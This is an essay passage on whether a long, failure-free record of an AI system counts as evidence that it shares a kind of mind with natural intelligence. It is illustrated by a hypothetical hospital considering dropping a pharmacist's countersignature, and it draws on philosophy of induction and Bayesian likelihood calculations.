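# Whether a Clean Track Record Is Evidence Against a Difference in Kind Between AI and Natural Intelligence

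## What the question asks and what the two views claim

A clean track record is a period of use in which nobody observed a serious failure. People disagree about what a long one is evidence of when the system is an artificial intelligence (AI). Some take it as a sign that larger and better-trained systems are closing the gap with human and animal minds. Others think that AI lacks something those minds have, and that the lack shows only in unfamiliar conditions, so years of use in familiar conditions would produce the same clean record whether or not anything was missing. The disagreement matters in practice because operators have to decide whether a good record justifies removing a check.

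In a hypothetical case, a group of hospitals uses an AI system to approve medication orders, and a pharmacist countersigns each approval. After a million orders, no patient is known to have been seriously harmed by any of them, and the managers propose to drop the countersignature.

The record is clean "so far as anyone knows," which could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody noticed. A bad dose may have harmed a patient whose decline had another likely explanation, or the pharmacist may have corrected one without logging it. The pharmacist is a safeguard, meaning a check outside the AI system. Other safeguards include a hardware interlock that physically blocks a dangerous action and a limit on where a system may operate. The million orders are therefore a record of the system and the pharmacist working together, but the managers propose to run the system alone.

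### Three claims that run together

When the managers call the system proven, they could mean that it is reliable in the conditions the record covers. They could also mean that it will be reliable in other conditions, such as a national drug shortage that pushes doctors towards substitutes they rarely prescribe. Or they could mean that it now understands medication much as a pharmacist does, and so is the same kind of mind. The million orders are direct evidence only about the first claim. The second also requires the premise that whatever produced the good approvals will keep working when the orders change. The third requires a premise about how the system produced the approvals, since quite different mechanisms can give the same answers.

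Reliability and sameness of mind are also separate properties. A pocket calculator does arithmetic reliably but has nothing like a mind, while a tired pharmacist has a human mind and makes mistakes. Natural intelligence (the intelligence of humans and other animals, which have bodies and must keep themselves alive) doesn't guarantee safety either. Baldi and Segerie argue in *The Parallels Between Natural and Artificial Intelligence Safety* that human history shows it to be unsafe, and they describe the layers of defence that nature and societies have put around it, from parental guidance to law enforcement. Even if the managers could show that their system had the same kind of mind as a pharmacist, they would still have to ask whether it should work unchecked.

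Even "reliable" can mean several things. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on aviation, nuclear power and the car industry to separate four properties of AI agents, systems that act through software tools as well as answer questions. A consistent agent behaves the same way each time it runs a task. A robust agent keeps performing well when conditions change, and a predictable one expresses confidence that matches its actual results. Safety, in their narrow sense, concerns how often an agent breaks set constraints and how bad the consequences are. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

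A clean record is mainly evidence of safety in that narrow sense. It is a poor guide to robustness. To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues run an agent on a set of tasks under ordinary conditions, then run it again after changing something that ought not to matter, such as a date format or the wording of an instruction. They divide the accuracy after the change by the ordinary accuracy. A million orders under ordinary conditions provide only the ordinary accuracy, so the accuracy after a change is still unknown.

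### Familiar and unfamiliar conditions

Current AI systems get their abilities from training, in which a program adjusts a model's parameters (its internal numbers) until the model's outputs fit a very large set of examples. Conditions are in-distribution when they are like those the system was trained on or has already processed in use. They are off-distribution when they differ from those conditions in a way that matters to the task. For example, a medication order in micrograms might well be off-distribution if every earlier order was in milligrams, whereas an order for a patient with a rare surname is new but not off-distribution.

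Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the conditions in which people tested a system and those in which they use it. In the discussion accompanying *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the essay's author gives the example of a car. It might be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track but 10% reliable, or not reliable at all, at high speed in cold rain. The figures are illustrative, but they show how a system can be reliable in a known setting without being robust to a new one.

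The essay also gives a real case in which no relevant track record could exist. Former colleagues of its author built a sensor for a spacecraft that would enter the Sun's corona. They could test it beforehand against heat and radiation, but it had to work the first time it entered the corona. The author argues that in such cases engineers need to understand the device well enough to extrapolate from the tests to the new environment, and that nobody yet understands advanced AI that well.

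### The scaling view

Scaling means making models larger and training them on more data with more computing power. Generalization means doing well on cases beyond the training examples. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) notes that models of this type follow scaling laws, which predict better generalization as pre-training grows. It then describes failures of generalization in those same models.

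On the scaling view, long reliable operation shows that larger and better-trained systems are closing the gap with embodied minds. Its supporters would tell the managers that an older, smaller system would have made serious mistakes early on, while this one has handled a million orders without one. They would argue that training at a larger scale gave it a more general grasp of medication, which should also help when a shortage changes the orders. On this view, the managers may gradually relax the check, as they would for a new pharmacist after a long probation.

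A search of writing from 2025 and 2026 found no full statement of this view. The person who comes closest to stating it is Blaise Agüera y Arcas, founder of a Google research group on biologically inspired computing, whom Crockett (2025) interviews in *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?* He defines intelligence by what it does, and compares it to wings, which let both insects and birds fly even though they are made of different materials. Poggio Lab's *Blaise Agüera y Arcas*, an announcement of a talk at MIT, summarizes his position as the claim that intelligence is "substrate-independent prediction" and that language models are "the real thing".

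He also gives a reason why training on prediction should produce more than memory. A learner can memorize the multiplication table for single digits, but the table for three-digit numbers is too large. To reproduce it compactly, the learner has to find something that works like a procedure for multiplying, which on his account requires understanding. He replies to sceptics who collect absurd answers that models give fewer and fewer of them. He cites the river-crossing puzzles, in which a traveller must ferry animals and goods across in the right order, and says that a claim that models failed at them was true six months earlier but no longer was.

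Agüera y Arcas bases his argument for the scaling view, that AI and natural intelligence are the same in kind, on what models can do and on the shrinking list of their mistakes. He does not cite a long period of use without serious failure, and his argument does not depend on hospitals having used models.

Nando de Freitas, then an executive at the AI company DeepMind, had made a blunter statement in 2022, writing that AI was "all about scale now" and "The Game is Over!" The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes these words in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence* to attack them. De Freitas was talking about how to build human-level AI, and he too made no appeal to a deployment record. A commenter on the LessWrong essay describes an attitude closer to that of the hospital managers, saying that many people distrust abstract arguments that the future will be different and prefer to go by current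 trends.

### The difference-in-kind view

On the difference-in-kind view, AI lacks something natural minds have, and the lack shows only in unfamiliar conditions. If this is right, the managers have learned how the system handles orders like the million it has seen, but not what it will do in the shortage. The countersignature they want to drop is the safeguard that might catch a bad approval then.

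Writers on this side disagree about what is missing. Marcus thinks it is the ability to form abstract rules. In a 2024 essay, *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, he argues that current machine learning is bad at outliers, cases unlike the training examples. He cites the engineer Phil Koopman's explanation of a crash involving a driver-assistance or self-driving system and an overturned double trailer. Koopman said the system had not been trained on pictures of a trailer in that position, whereas a person would have seen that something big was in the road. A driver who knows the rule "don't run into big things" doesn't need to have seen an overturned trailer before.

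Others argue that AI falls short because it has no body. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) attributes the models' systematic errors about the physical world to their lack of the sensory and motor experience that humans and many animals have. Another survey, *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), claims that embodied agents are more robust and adapt better to a changing world. Foresight Institute's *Embodied Natural Intelligence VS Embodied AI*, which summarizes a talk by Tarin Ziyaee, Michael Levin and Josh Bongard, adds that natural systems can operate devices unlike any they encountered during their evolution, as when a monkey drives a car.

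*Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) emphasizes continuous learning. A trained language model's parameters stop changing when training ends, while brains keep adapting. The paper treats the resulting failures as structural consequences of the whole approach that later versions will not correct. Noema's *AI Is Evolving* instead predicts that the separation between training and running a model is temporary and that more sophisticated AI will learn continuously, as people do.

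*Cultivating Machine Intelligence* also describes how a lack could stay hidden. A language model produces the most plausible continuation of a text. If the training data contain the right answer, the plausible continuation is usually true, and the model looks knowledgeable. If they do not, the model still produces something plausible instead of abstaining. An observer who asks only questions covered by the training data therefore sees no difference between a system that knows the answers and one that continues text.

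These sources do not quite state the difference-in-kind view either. Marcus holds that failures cluster outside the training distribution, but he thinks the missing element is a type of computation, which he expects machines combining neural networks with explicit rules could have. The survey of reasoning failures does make the comparison with embodied minds, but the errors it describes are visible ones in basic physical reasoning. The LessWrong argument about distribution shift would also apply to a car, so it does not depend on a comparison with minds.

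The difference-in-kind view is also distinct from the more sweeping view that a model cannot be intelligent "no matter what a model does", which Long Now's *Life, Intelligence, Consciousness* criticises. No record could count for or against that sweeping view. The difference-in-kind view predicts worse behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, so good behaviour there would count against it.

### The crux

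Someone from each side could read the same million entries and dispute none of them. They would disagree about whether those entries are correlated with the failures that matter. On the difference-in-kind view, in its strict form, they are not: the chance of a serious failure in the shortage is the same after a thousand clean orders as after a million. If F is a serious failure in an off-distribution episode, and n is the number of clean in-distribution tasks so far, then

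P(F | n clean tasks) = P(F), whatever n is.

If AI differs in kind from natural intelligence, a longer clean record adds no evidence that the system will handle the shortage. The managers could reasonably require a perfect record before trusting the system, since a bad one would rule it out, but a perfect record would not give them a reason to drop the check. On the scaling view, the same general competence produces success in both settings, so each clean order makes failure in the shortage a little less likely.

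The two sides use multiplication to illustrate opposing views. Agüera y Arcas uses it to explain how compression pushes a model towards a general procedure. Marcus uses it in his 2024 essay to argue that no such procedure forms. He says models make mistakes on large multiplications because no training set can sample them all.

Some positions fall between these two views. In experiments on small networks in the 1990s, Marcus found that they generalized modestly near the training examples and failed systematically far from them. If large models behave the same way, a clean record is informative about slightly unfamiliar orders but less informative about stranger ones. A defender of scaling can also argue that the strange cases will arrive slowly. The LessWrong essay considers the objection that trial and error may be enough if AI improves gradually and operators can test each version at low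 stakes. Its author answers that, however gradual the path, the world in which very capable systems eventually act will differ greatly from any safe test.

A harder problem is that tasks unfamiliar to a model can become familiar. Marcus's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (2025) discusses experiments by Apple researchers on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between pegs without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A Claude model scored below 80% with seven discs and almost never solved eight. Marcus warned that success with four discs can "seduce" an observer into thinking the model has found a general solution. Readers soon commented that other models had solved eight and nine discs, though these were single informal attempts. A supporter of scaling sees such reports as evidence that the gap is closing. Someone who believes in a difference in kind can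 reply that the eight-disc puzzle has become familiar and that models will fail at some other task because they still lack the same ability.

How strongly the million orders count as evidence depends on exposure, the number of off-distribution episodes in the record. There might be none, or several hundred that nobody marked as strange. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observed record is on one hypothesis than on the other. If exposure is zero and both hypotheses predict good performance on routine orders, the ratio is one, and the record gives no reason to prefer either. The managers may also disagree about how probable each hypothesis was before they saw the record. In that case, an assessor can use conservative Bayesian inference to find the lowest confidence compatible with the prior beliefs they can justify.

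Both sides also appeal to human error. Agüera y Arcas complains of a double standard, and recalls a public debate in which the AI scientist Melanie Mitchell said that language models lack common sense and then got one of his common-sense examples wrong herself. Marcus grants that people make errors but thinks the models make the kind that would alarm a parent. This comparison can be made exact by measuring error consistency, the degree to which two systems fail on the same items beyond what their error rates alone would produce. If the hospital's system and its pharmacist confuse the same drug names, the countersignature adds little on those orders, but if they confuse different ones, each can catch the other's mistakes and the managers would lose more by dropping it.

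## Philosophical arguments about kinds and induction

The debate over whether minds differ in degree or in kind predates AI. Two minds differ in degree when one has more of what both have, and in kind when one has something the other lacks altogether or works by a different process. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin accepted that a large mental gap separates humans from even the cleverest animals, but he called it "certainly one of degree and not of kind." He thought the gap in mental power between a lamprey and an ape was wider than the gap between an ape and a person, even though intermediate animals fill it.

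Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, argue that the most distinctive human achievements, such as symphonies and scientific theories, need language together with invention, complex inference, a body and self-awareness. Many animals have all of these except complex language, so Pothos and Widdows reject a qualitative difference between human and animal intelligence. Chatbots have complex language but lack a body and, apparently, self-awareness.

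Darwin's argument doesn't directly apply to AI. It concerned minds that developed gradually from common ancestors, so that a series of intermediate minds once linked them. No such series links people to language models, although people wrote most of what the models learned from. A claim of continuity between AI and natural intelligence therefore needs a separate argument, as does a claim of a break.

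### Arguments that AI lacks something

One argument for a difference in kind concerns how words get their meaning. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, presents the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's 1990 version. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary can look up symbol after symbol without ever reaching anything that isn't a symbol. A model that learns only from text is in a similar position. It learns that "fire" tends to occur near "heat", "smoke" and "danger", but it has never encountered fire. Bakshi also cites the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, who argue that people build abstract concepts out of bodily ones, as when they think of understanding an idea as grasping an object.

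Enactivists hold that a mind arises from a living body's dealings with its surroundings. They add that an organism has something at stake because it must find food and avoid injury to survive. Bakshi similarly argues that limited calories constrained the size of human brains and that physical vulnerability shaped how people plan and treat risk. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients who could still reason logically but made systematically poor decisions after losing access to the bodily signals that normally influence a choice.

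A medication system has no such signals, and nothing happens to it when it approves a lethal dose. If caution in strange situations comes from having something to lose, the system might do very well on routine orders and then approve orders in a drug shortage with the same confidence. The argument depends mostly on that premise. Engineers can also train a system to stop and ask for help, and how well such training works is an empirical question.

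Engineers can also give a model cameras and arms. Bakshi accepts that some robots now learn from real movement data, but argues that they learn in the wrong order. They get their concepts from text and images on the internet and train in movement afterwards, whereas a child handles cups before it can say "cup". It isn't obvious why the order should matter once the learning is complete. To show that it does, someone would have to find situations in which concepts learned in the robot's order fail and a child's don't.

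The AI researcher François Chollet draws a different contrast, between having a skill and being able to acquire skills. Bakshi reports that in 2019 Chollet proposed measuring general intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills from little experience. A pharmacist who meets a new drug can read the leaflet and adjust the same day. A system that needed ten thousand sample orders to adjust could have an equally good record on existing drugs, and that record would not show the difference until a new drug arrived.

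This contrast fits the idea of a hidden lack well, but efficiency is a quantity, so a difference on Chollet's measure could equally be one of degree. He also built a test of this efficiency, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, notes that OpenAI had announced a "breakthrough" on this test. A supporter of scaling can take such a result as a sign that models now acquire skills efficiently, while a sceptic has to argue that a system can pass the test without that ability.

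### Arguments that scale is enough

Kriuk (2026), in the self-published book *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, clearly states the scaling view in order to attack it. That view holds that narrow and general intelligence differ in quantity. The structure of general intelligence is already present in the regularities of large and varied data, and a large enough model will extract it. On this account, a body matters to people as a source of information, and a model can get the same information another way. For example, a model has never felt heat, but it has learned from millions of sentences by people who have. Agüera y Arcas's argument about multiplication tables gives a reason why a model would extract the structure, since a compact procedure takes less room than a list of cases.

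Kriuk accepts that scale has let models cover a very wide range of tasks, but objects that people still have to choose the prompts and training settings, and that a model doesn't change its own structure to suit a problem. A large language model doesn't become a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions) when a decision tree would solve the problem better. But a person doesn't either, so a fixed structure alone can't be what separates AI from natural minds.

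Bakshi also argues against relying on scale, but concedes that it "goes beyond the available evidence" to claim that a system without a body cannot achieve general intelligence. Evidence from several fields supports the weaker claim that human concepts draw on sensing and acting. Bakshi defends a moderate claim, that a body provides cognitive structures that training on language alone cannot. This claim has less force against systems that also learn from images or from robots' movements. Bakshi leaves open whether a system without those structures lacks something essential or merely has a different kind of intelligence.

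Bakshi's broader main thesis is that general intelligence has many separate requirements. The paper lists 23, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and argues that none reduces to another, so progress on one does not bring progress on the rest. For instance, a system could connect every word to the right object but know only which things occur together, not what would happen if someone intervened. This example shows that grounding and causal reasoning are different abilities, but it doesn't rule out training that produces both at once, as a child's upbringing does.

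Bakshi takes non-reducibility from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that the kinds of thing one science studies can be made of many different things at the level below, as money can be coins or ledger entries. The same idea also supports the opposing view, because Agüera y Arcas's comparison of intelligence with wings depends on it. Bakshi also acknowledges that humans are the only known example of general intelligence. With only one example, it is hard to distinguish what any general intelligence must have from what humans happen to have.

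More data on scaling may not end the dispute. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) argues that researchers interpret the same results through prior beliefs that they rarely state. Realists believe that intelligence is a single capacity, which different systems have to different extents. Pluralists believe that there are many capacities, each tied to an environment, with no common scale. When larger models improve smoothly across many tasks, realists see convergence on general intelligence, while pluralists see developers getting better at their own benchmarks. When an ability seems to appear suddenly at a certain size, realists see a real leap, while pluralists suspect that pass-or-fail scoring makes gradual improvement look sudden. Realists attribute failures to missing components that engineers will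 add, while pluralists take them as evidence of a deep mismatch.

A definition that Oldenburg and colleagues quote from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter helps to locate the disagreement. It measures the intelligence of an agent π as a weighted sum over environments:

Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) × V(μ, π), summed over all environments μ.

Here V(μ, π) is how well the agent does in environment μ, and w(μ) is the weight of that environment. The hospital group's million medication orders give a good estimate of V for one environment, or for a few similar ones. Realists can expect V to be high in other environments too, because they think one capacity produces good performance in all of them. Pluralists deny that the values belong on one scale, and see no reason to infer one from another.

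### Why one case is sometimes enough

Whether AI belongs to the same kind as natural intelligence matters to the managers because people use kinds to generalize. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill examined this use of kinds in *A System of Logic*. He described the simplest form of induction as expecting that what people have "found true once or several times, and never yet found false" will be true again. A clean track record invites this inference. Mill's cautionary example was the belief that all swans are white, which he thought Europeans had held for fifty centuries, based on uniform experience, before anyone reported an exception.

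Mill also argued that induction goes from the known to the unknown, and that time has nothing to do with it. People have the same grounds for believing that fire will burn tomorrow as for believing that it is burning today in a distant country. The drug shortage is therefore a problem because the managers don't know how the system will perform in it, not because it lies in the future. They would face the same gap in their knowledge today if they installed the system in a children's hospital after using it only for adults.

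Counting cases doesn't explain why some generalizations are much safer than others. Mill asked why a single instance is sometimes enough for a general conclusion, while thousands of instances without a known exception sometimes establish very little. He thought that whoever could answer "knows more of the philosophy of logic than the wisest of the ancients". According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill's answer began from the many generalizations people have already made successfully, which together justify the belief that every type of event has discoverable causes. An investigator who can list the possible causes can then rule them out until one is left.

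Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences of the same form. The first is that because some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, all samples do. The second is that because some samples of wax melt at 91°C, all samples do. Chemists accept the first after testing a few samples, but the second is weak however many are tested. This is because bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" refers to various mixtures of hydrocarbons. A few elements, such as sulphur, are exceptions because they have forms with different melting points.

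Norton concludes that no universal rule makes an induction good. Each good induction depends on a fact about its own subject, such as the uniformity of elements. He considers the reply that people should generalize only over "uniform" things. He argues that nobody can explain what "uniform" means without either mentioning facts about bismuth and wax or describing it as whatever makes the inference work. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, a paper about his theory, says that such a fact gives a reason to believe that the observed sample represents the wider population, though later evidence could defeat that reason.

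On this theory, the managers should ask which facts make their million orders representative. The AI system resembles bismuth in that copies of the same model with the same settings are identical, so experience with one copy supports conclusions about the others far better than experience with one pharmacist does about her colleagues. But the tasks are more like the wax. "Medication orders" covers a family of tasks, and success with some of them is a poor guide to the rest unless the managers know what the tasks have in common for this system.

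Removing the safeguard may also change the orders doctors write. Bakshi cites the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that models fitted to historical data fail when governments use them to choose new policies, because the policies change the behaviour behind the data. Doctors may double-check unusual orders because they expect a call from the pharmacist, and may stop double-checking once nobody countersigns.

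Norton connects his melting points to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Similarly, every order so far fits both the hypothesis that the managers' system approves orders safely and the hypothesis that it approves them safely while supplies are normal and dangerously otherwise.

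Most people would call the second hypothesis contrived, as they would "grue". The philosopher W. V. Quine explained this by saying that "green" names a natural kind and "grue" does not. Norton objects that there is no universal account of natural kinds, and that scientists learn what the kinds are from their current theories. Those theories are well developed for emeralds, but no comparable theory shows that "normal supplies" is as irrelevant to a language model as a calendar date is to an emerald. The hypothesis isn't contrived if the system learned from orders written when supplies were normal.

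### The driving test

A short observation can establish a lot when the observer already knows a good deal, as in a driving test. In a forty-minute test, a candidate might meet no flood, overturned lorry or child in a costume, yet the examiner is willing to let the candidate drive for decades. Forty minutes are enough because the examiner already knows that the candidate has spent at least seventeen years or so moving among solid objects, can recognize a child in any costume and doesn't want to be hurt. The test only has to check the things that vary between candidates, such as whether they look in the mirror and know the signs.

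The examiner relies on knowledge of people as the chemist relies on knowledge of elements, and this knowledge can also fail. If the examiner learned that a candidate was prone to blackouts, forty good minutes would no longer be enough, because the candidate would differ from other people in an important way that the test was not designed to detect.

Roitblat makes a similar point about intelligence tests. When psychologists test a person, they assume that the person has human intelligence and measure how much. They use easily scored indirect signs, such as the size of a child's vocabulary, because these tend to go with other abilities. An English vocabulary test would mislead them even about a human child who grew up speaking Spanish. With a machine, the question is whether it has this sort of intelligence at all. Its designers determine its vocabulary, and its training data contain many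 similar tests, so a high score is no longer a sign of the abilities it indicates in a person.

An AI driver that completes the same forty minutes perfectly has therefore given the examiner much less information than a human candidate would. The examiner can apply what everyone knows about people only if the AI is the same kind of mind. Otherwise, the examiner needs a longer record, a more varied one or some other source of knowledge. But losing this reason for confidence isn't evidence that the AI is dangerous. Membership of a familiar kind is only one of the facts that can support a generalization. A pocket calculator has even less in common with a person, yet people trust it with sums that nobody has ever tried because engineers know how its circuits add.

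### Inferring the method from the success

Roitblat goes further and argues that a system's success can't show how it succeeded. He rejects the inference that a system has general intelligence because it passed a test that any system with general intelligence would pass. This inference is invalid, a fallacy called affirming the consequent. In his example, missing cookies don't show who emptied the jar. Passing an exam also doesn't show whether the candidate knew the subject or had only the answer key.

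Roitblat applies the argument to Chollet's ARC. People could generate the possible grid patterns in advance, label the sensible ones and record the rule that each one illustrates. A model could then pass by looking up the labels, and the abstraction and reasoning would all have come from the labellers. He argues that a high score alone couldn't rule this out, though he doesn't claim that any high-scoring model worked this way.

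His second example shows two methods that agree on one problem and differ on the next. The first problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are cut off. A computer could try every arrangement and find that none works. A person might notice that each domino must cover one square of each colour, but the missing corners are the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain. Both methods give the right answer, but for a much larger board the person can answer at once, while the computer has to start again with far more arrangements to try. Someone who had seen only the answers for the ordinary board could not tell which method had produced them.

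This is correct as a point about deduction, since no number of successful medication orders entails that the system understands medication. But Roitblat overstates the conclusion when he writes that benchmarks are of no value for inferring the cause of a success. Scientists routinely infer causes from effects without claiming that the effects entail them. Missing cookies don't prove that the child left alone in the kitchen took them, but they make it more likely, and they make it less likely that everyone in the house is on a diet. By Bayes' theorem, an observation raises the probability of a hypothesis whenever the observation is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Roitblat himself assumes that evidence comes in different strengths when he demands strong evidence before anyone credits a machine with human-like intelligence.

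The supporter of scaling can be right that a clean record is evidence of general competence, even if the sceptic is also right that it doesn't favour general competence over competence limited to familiar cases. Suppose the managers initially gave a 50% chance that the system was incompetent, a 30% chance that it was competent only on familiar orders, and a 20% chance that it was competent generally. Suppose also that an incompetent system would certainly have failed by now, and that either kind of competent system would certainly have a clean record. After the million orders, incompetence is ruled out, and the chances of general and narrow competence have both doubled, to 40% and 60% respectively. Another million orders of the same sort would change neither figure.

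### Severe tests

Norton explains why fitting the evidence isn't enough for a hypothesis to be supported by it. Euclidean geometry entails that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. So does Euclidean geometry combined with Freudian psychology, but measuring a triangle doesn't support Freudian psychology. Norton also reports a further condition from the philosopher Deborah Mayo's 1996 work, that a hypothesis must pass a severe test, meaning one it would be very unlikely to pass if it were false. Replacing the bulb in a dead lamp is a severe test of whether the old bulb had burnt out, because a new bulb would hardly ever fix any other fault.

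Mayo's condition applies to a test and a particular claim together, so the same million orders can test one claim severely and another not at all. A clean record over those orders severely tests the claim that the system and the pharmacist together cause serious harm in fewer than one routine order in a hundred thousand, provided that someone would have noticed the harm. If the claim were false, we would expect about ten or more serious failures in a million orders, and a clean record would be very unlikely.

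The record doesn't test the claim that the system will work safely alone in a shortage. It contains no shortage, and the pharmacist was always there, so it would look the same if the claim were false. Giving the system orders from a past shortage for an afternoon, with some planted errors and the pharmacist's corrections withheld, would test the claim more severely than another year of routine use. The testers would have to use orders that weren't in the model's training data, and Roitblat warns that a published benchmark is likely to end up in the training data of later models. The test would also cover only the type of shortage the testers had thought of.

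Success at many different kinds of task is better evidence for a single general ability than a long record at one kind. Norton describes how the physicist Jean Perrin supported the existence of atoms by showing that roughly a dozen different methods gave about the same value for Avogadro's number, which fixes the size of atoms. This agreement would be an astonishing coincidence if there were no atoms. A supporter of scaling can similarly argue that a single general ability would explain why models succeed at law, medicine, programming and poetry. But the training data also cover these subjects, so pluralists can explain the successes by the breadth of the data, as Oldenburg and colleagues report. Success on tasks with no close counterpart in the data would be harder for them to explain.

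Mayo's condition applies equally to the difference-in-kind view. If its supporters explain every AI success on a strange task by saying the task must have been familiar, no result could count against the view, and a failure can't count for it either. They need to specify beforehand which tasks are unfamiliar. They also need to show that a natural mind would probably have succeeded, since a failure that a person would have shared is no evidence of a difference between AI and natural intelligence.

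### A difference in kind without failure, and failure without a difference

Neither a difference in kind nor failure in unfamiliar conditions implies the other, though both sides tend to assume that they go together. Chess programs work by searching through possible moves, which Roitblat contrasts with the general intelligence that some people once thought chess would require. Such a program differs in kind from a human player, yet it can handle positions that no player has ever reached, because the same search applies to any legal position.

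Failures can also occur without a difference in kind. A pharmacist trained to read doses in milligrams may misread an order in micrograms, though she and the colleague who catches the mistake both have human minds. The desert ant in Oldenburg and colleagues' account navigates well over bare ground by a method that would work badly in a forest. Systems without minds can fail this way too, as when software that had worked on the Ariane 4 rocket failed on the first flight of Ariane 5.

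The managers' decision to drop the countersignature could therefore be right or wrong whether or not they are correct about the system's kind. To decide, they need to know how well the system's method works alone in a shortage.

A difference in kind still matters indirectly to the decision. Hospitals know from long experience that pharmacists misread labels when tired and confuse drugs with similar names, and they have designed their checks accordingly. A system that works by a different process may fail less often, but that experience is a poor guide to what mistakes it will make and which checks would catch them.

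## Probability theory: how far a clean record can move belief

By Bayes' theorem, the odds on a hypothesis after seeing some evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If the hospital managers give the scaling view a 20% chance of being right and the difference-in-kind view 80%, their odds on scaling are 1 to 4. A record four times as probable on the scaling view as on the difference-in-kind view would bring them to even odds.

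### Exposure and length

Suppose a record contains n orders, each with probability e of being off-distribution. On the difference-in-kind view, the system makes a serious error on an off-distribution order with probability q; on the scaling view, that probability is a much smaller s. Both views predict the same near-perfect results on familiar orders, so those orders favour neither view.

For an order to cause a failure of the disputed sort, it has to be off-distribution and the system has to get it wrong. The chance of both is eq on the difference-in-kind view and es on the scaling view. If the orders are independent, the chance that n of them pass without such a failure is

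P(clean | difference in kind) = (1 − eq)^n ≈ exp(−neq)

P(clean | scaling) = (1 − es)^n ≈ exp(−nes)

where exp(x) means 2.718 raised to the power x. Dividing the second line by the first gives the likelihood ratio in favour of the scaling view:

likelihood ratio ≈ exp(ne(q − s)).

The length of the record, n, appears only in the product ne, the number of off-distribution orders the managers should expect it to contain. Suppose the system gets one in ten of these orders wrong if AI differs in kind (q = 0.1), and one in ten thousand if the scaling view is right (s = 0.0001). For a million clean orders, the result depends on e as follows.

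| Chance that an order is off-distribution (e) | Off-distribution orders expected in a million | Likelihood ratio for the scaling view | Chance of the scaling view, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 22,000 | over 99.9% |

Every row describes a clean record of the same length, but the managers should hardly change their minds if one order in the million is strange, and should be almost certain of the scaling view if a hundred are. If one order in a hundred were strange, a clean record of only 10,000 orders would be as strong evidence as the one in the last row. If an auditor had counted exactly 100 strange orders in the record, the ratio would be higher still, about 37,000, because the true number could no longer be smaller than expected.

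Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.001, so that the system gets only one strange order in a thousand wrong, would cut the ratio for a hundred such orders from 22,000 to about 1.1. A supporter of the difference-in-kind view might therefore object that 0.1 is too high. But a lower q also makes the supposed lack less dangerous, and supporters have to fix the value before they see the record, as with any severe test.

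One failure on a strange order could change the odds far more than the clean orders did. Failure on any given strange order is a thousand times more probable on the difference-in-kind view, since q is a thousand times s. If the managers expected ten strange orders, a record with exactly one such failure would favour a difference in kind by about 370 to 1. If they expected a hundred, the same record would favour the scaling view by about 22 to 1, because they would expect about ten failures if there were a difference in kind.

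### Uncertain exposure

Hospitals don't usually note whether an order was strange, so the managers may not know e. Suppose they think that one in a million and one in 10,000 are equally likely. They can't simply use the average, about one in 20,000, which would give a ratio of about 155. Instead they have to average the chance of a clean record over the two possibilities:

P(clean | difference in kind) ≈ ½ exp(−0.1) + ½ exp(−10) ≈ 0.452

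P(clean | scaling) ≈ ½ exp(−0.0001) + ½ exp(−0.01) ≈ 0.995

The ratio is only about 2.2. If AI differs in kind, a clean record would be very surprising with a hundred strange orders but not with one. Someone who believes in a difference in kind should therefore conclude that the orders were easy, and lower the chance that e was one in 10,000 from 50% to about one in 20,000. For a supporter of scaling, that chance stays close to 50%, since the system would probably have handled a hundred strange orders anyway. A clean record is evidence about both the system and the conditions, and people can disagree about which it reflects.

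Ten million clean orders would raise the ratio from 2.2 to about 5.2. A hundred million would raise it to about 30,000, because even the lower value of e would then imply a hundred strange orders. The managers could learn more by having someone go through the existing million orders. Depending on what that person found, the ratio would move towards 1.1 or towards 22,000.

Sometimes a clean record of any length is only limited evidence against a difference in kind. If there is a probability z that the record will never include relevant strange conditions, the likelihood ratio favoring the scaling view can't exceed 1/z, because a clean record has a probability of at least z under the difference-in-kind view and at most 1 under the scaling view. With a 20% chance that nothing resembling a national shortage will ever occur while the system is on trial, the ratio can't exceed 5, even after a billion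 orders.

### Limits on the failure rate

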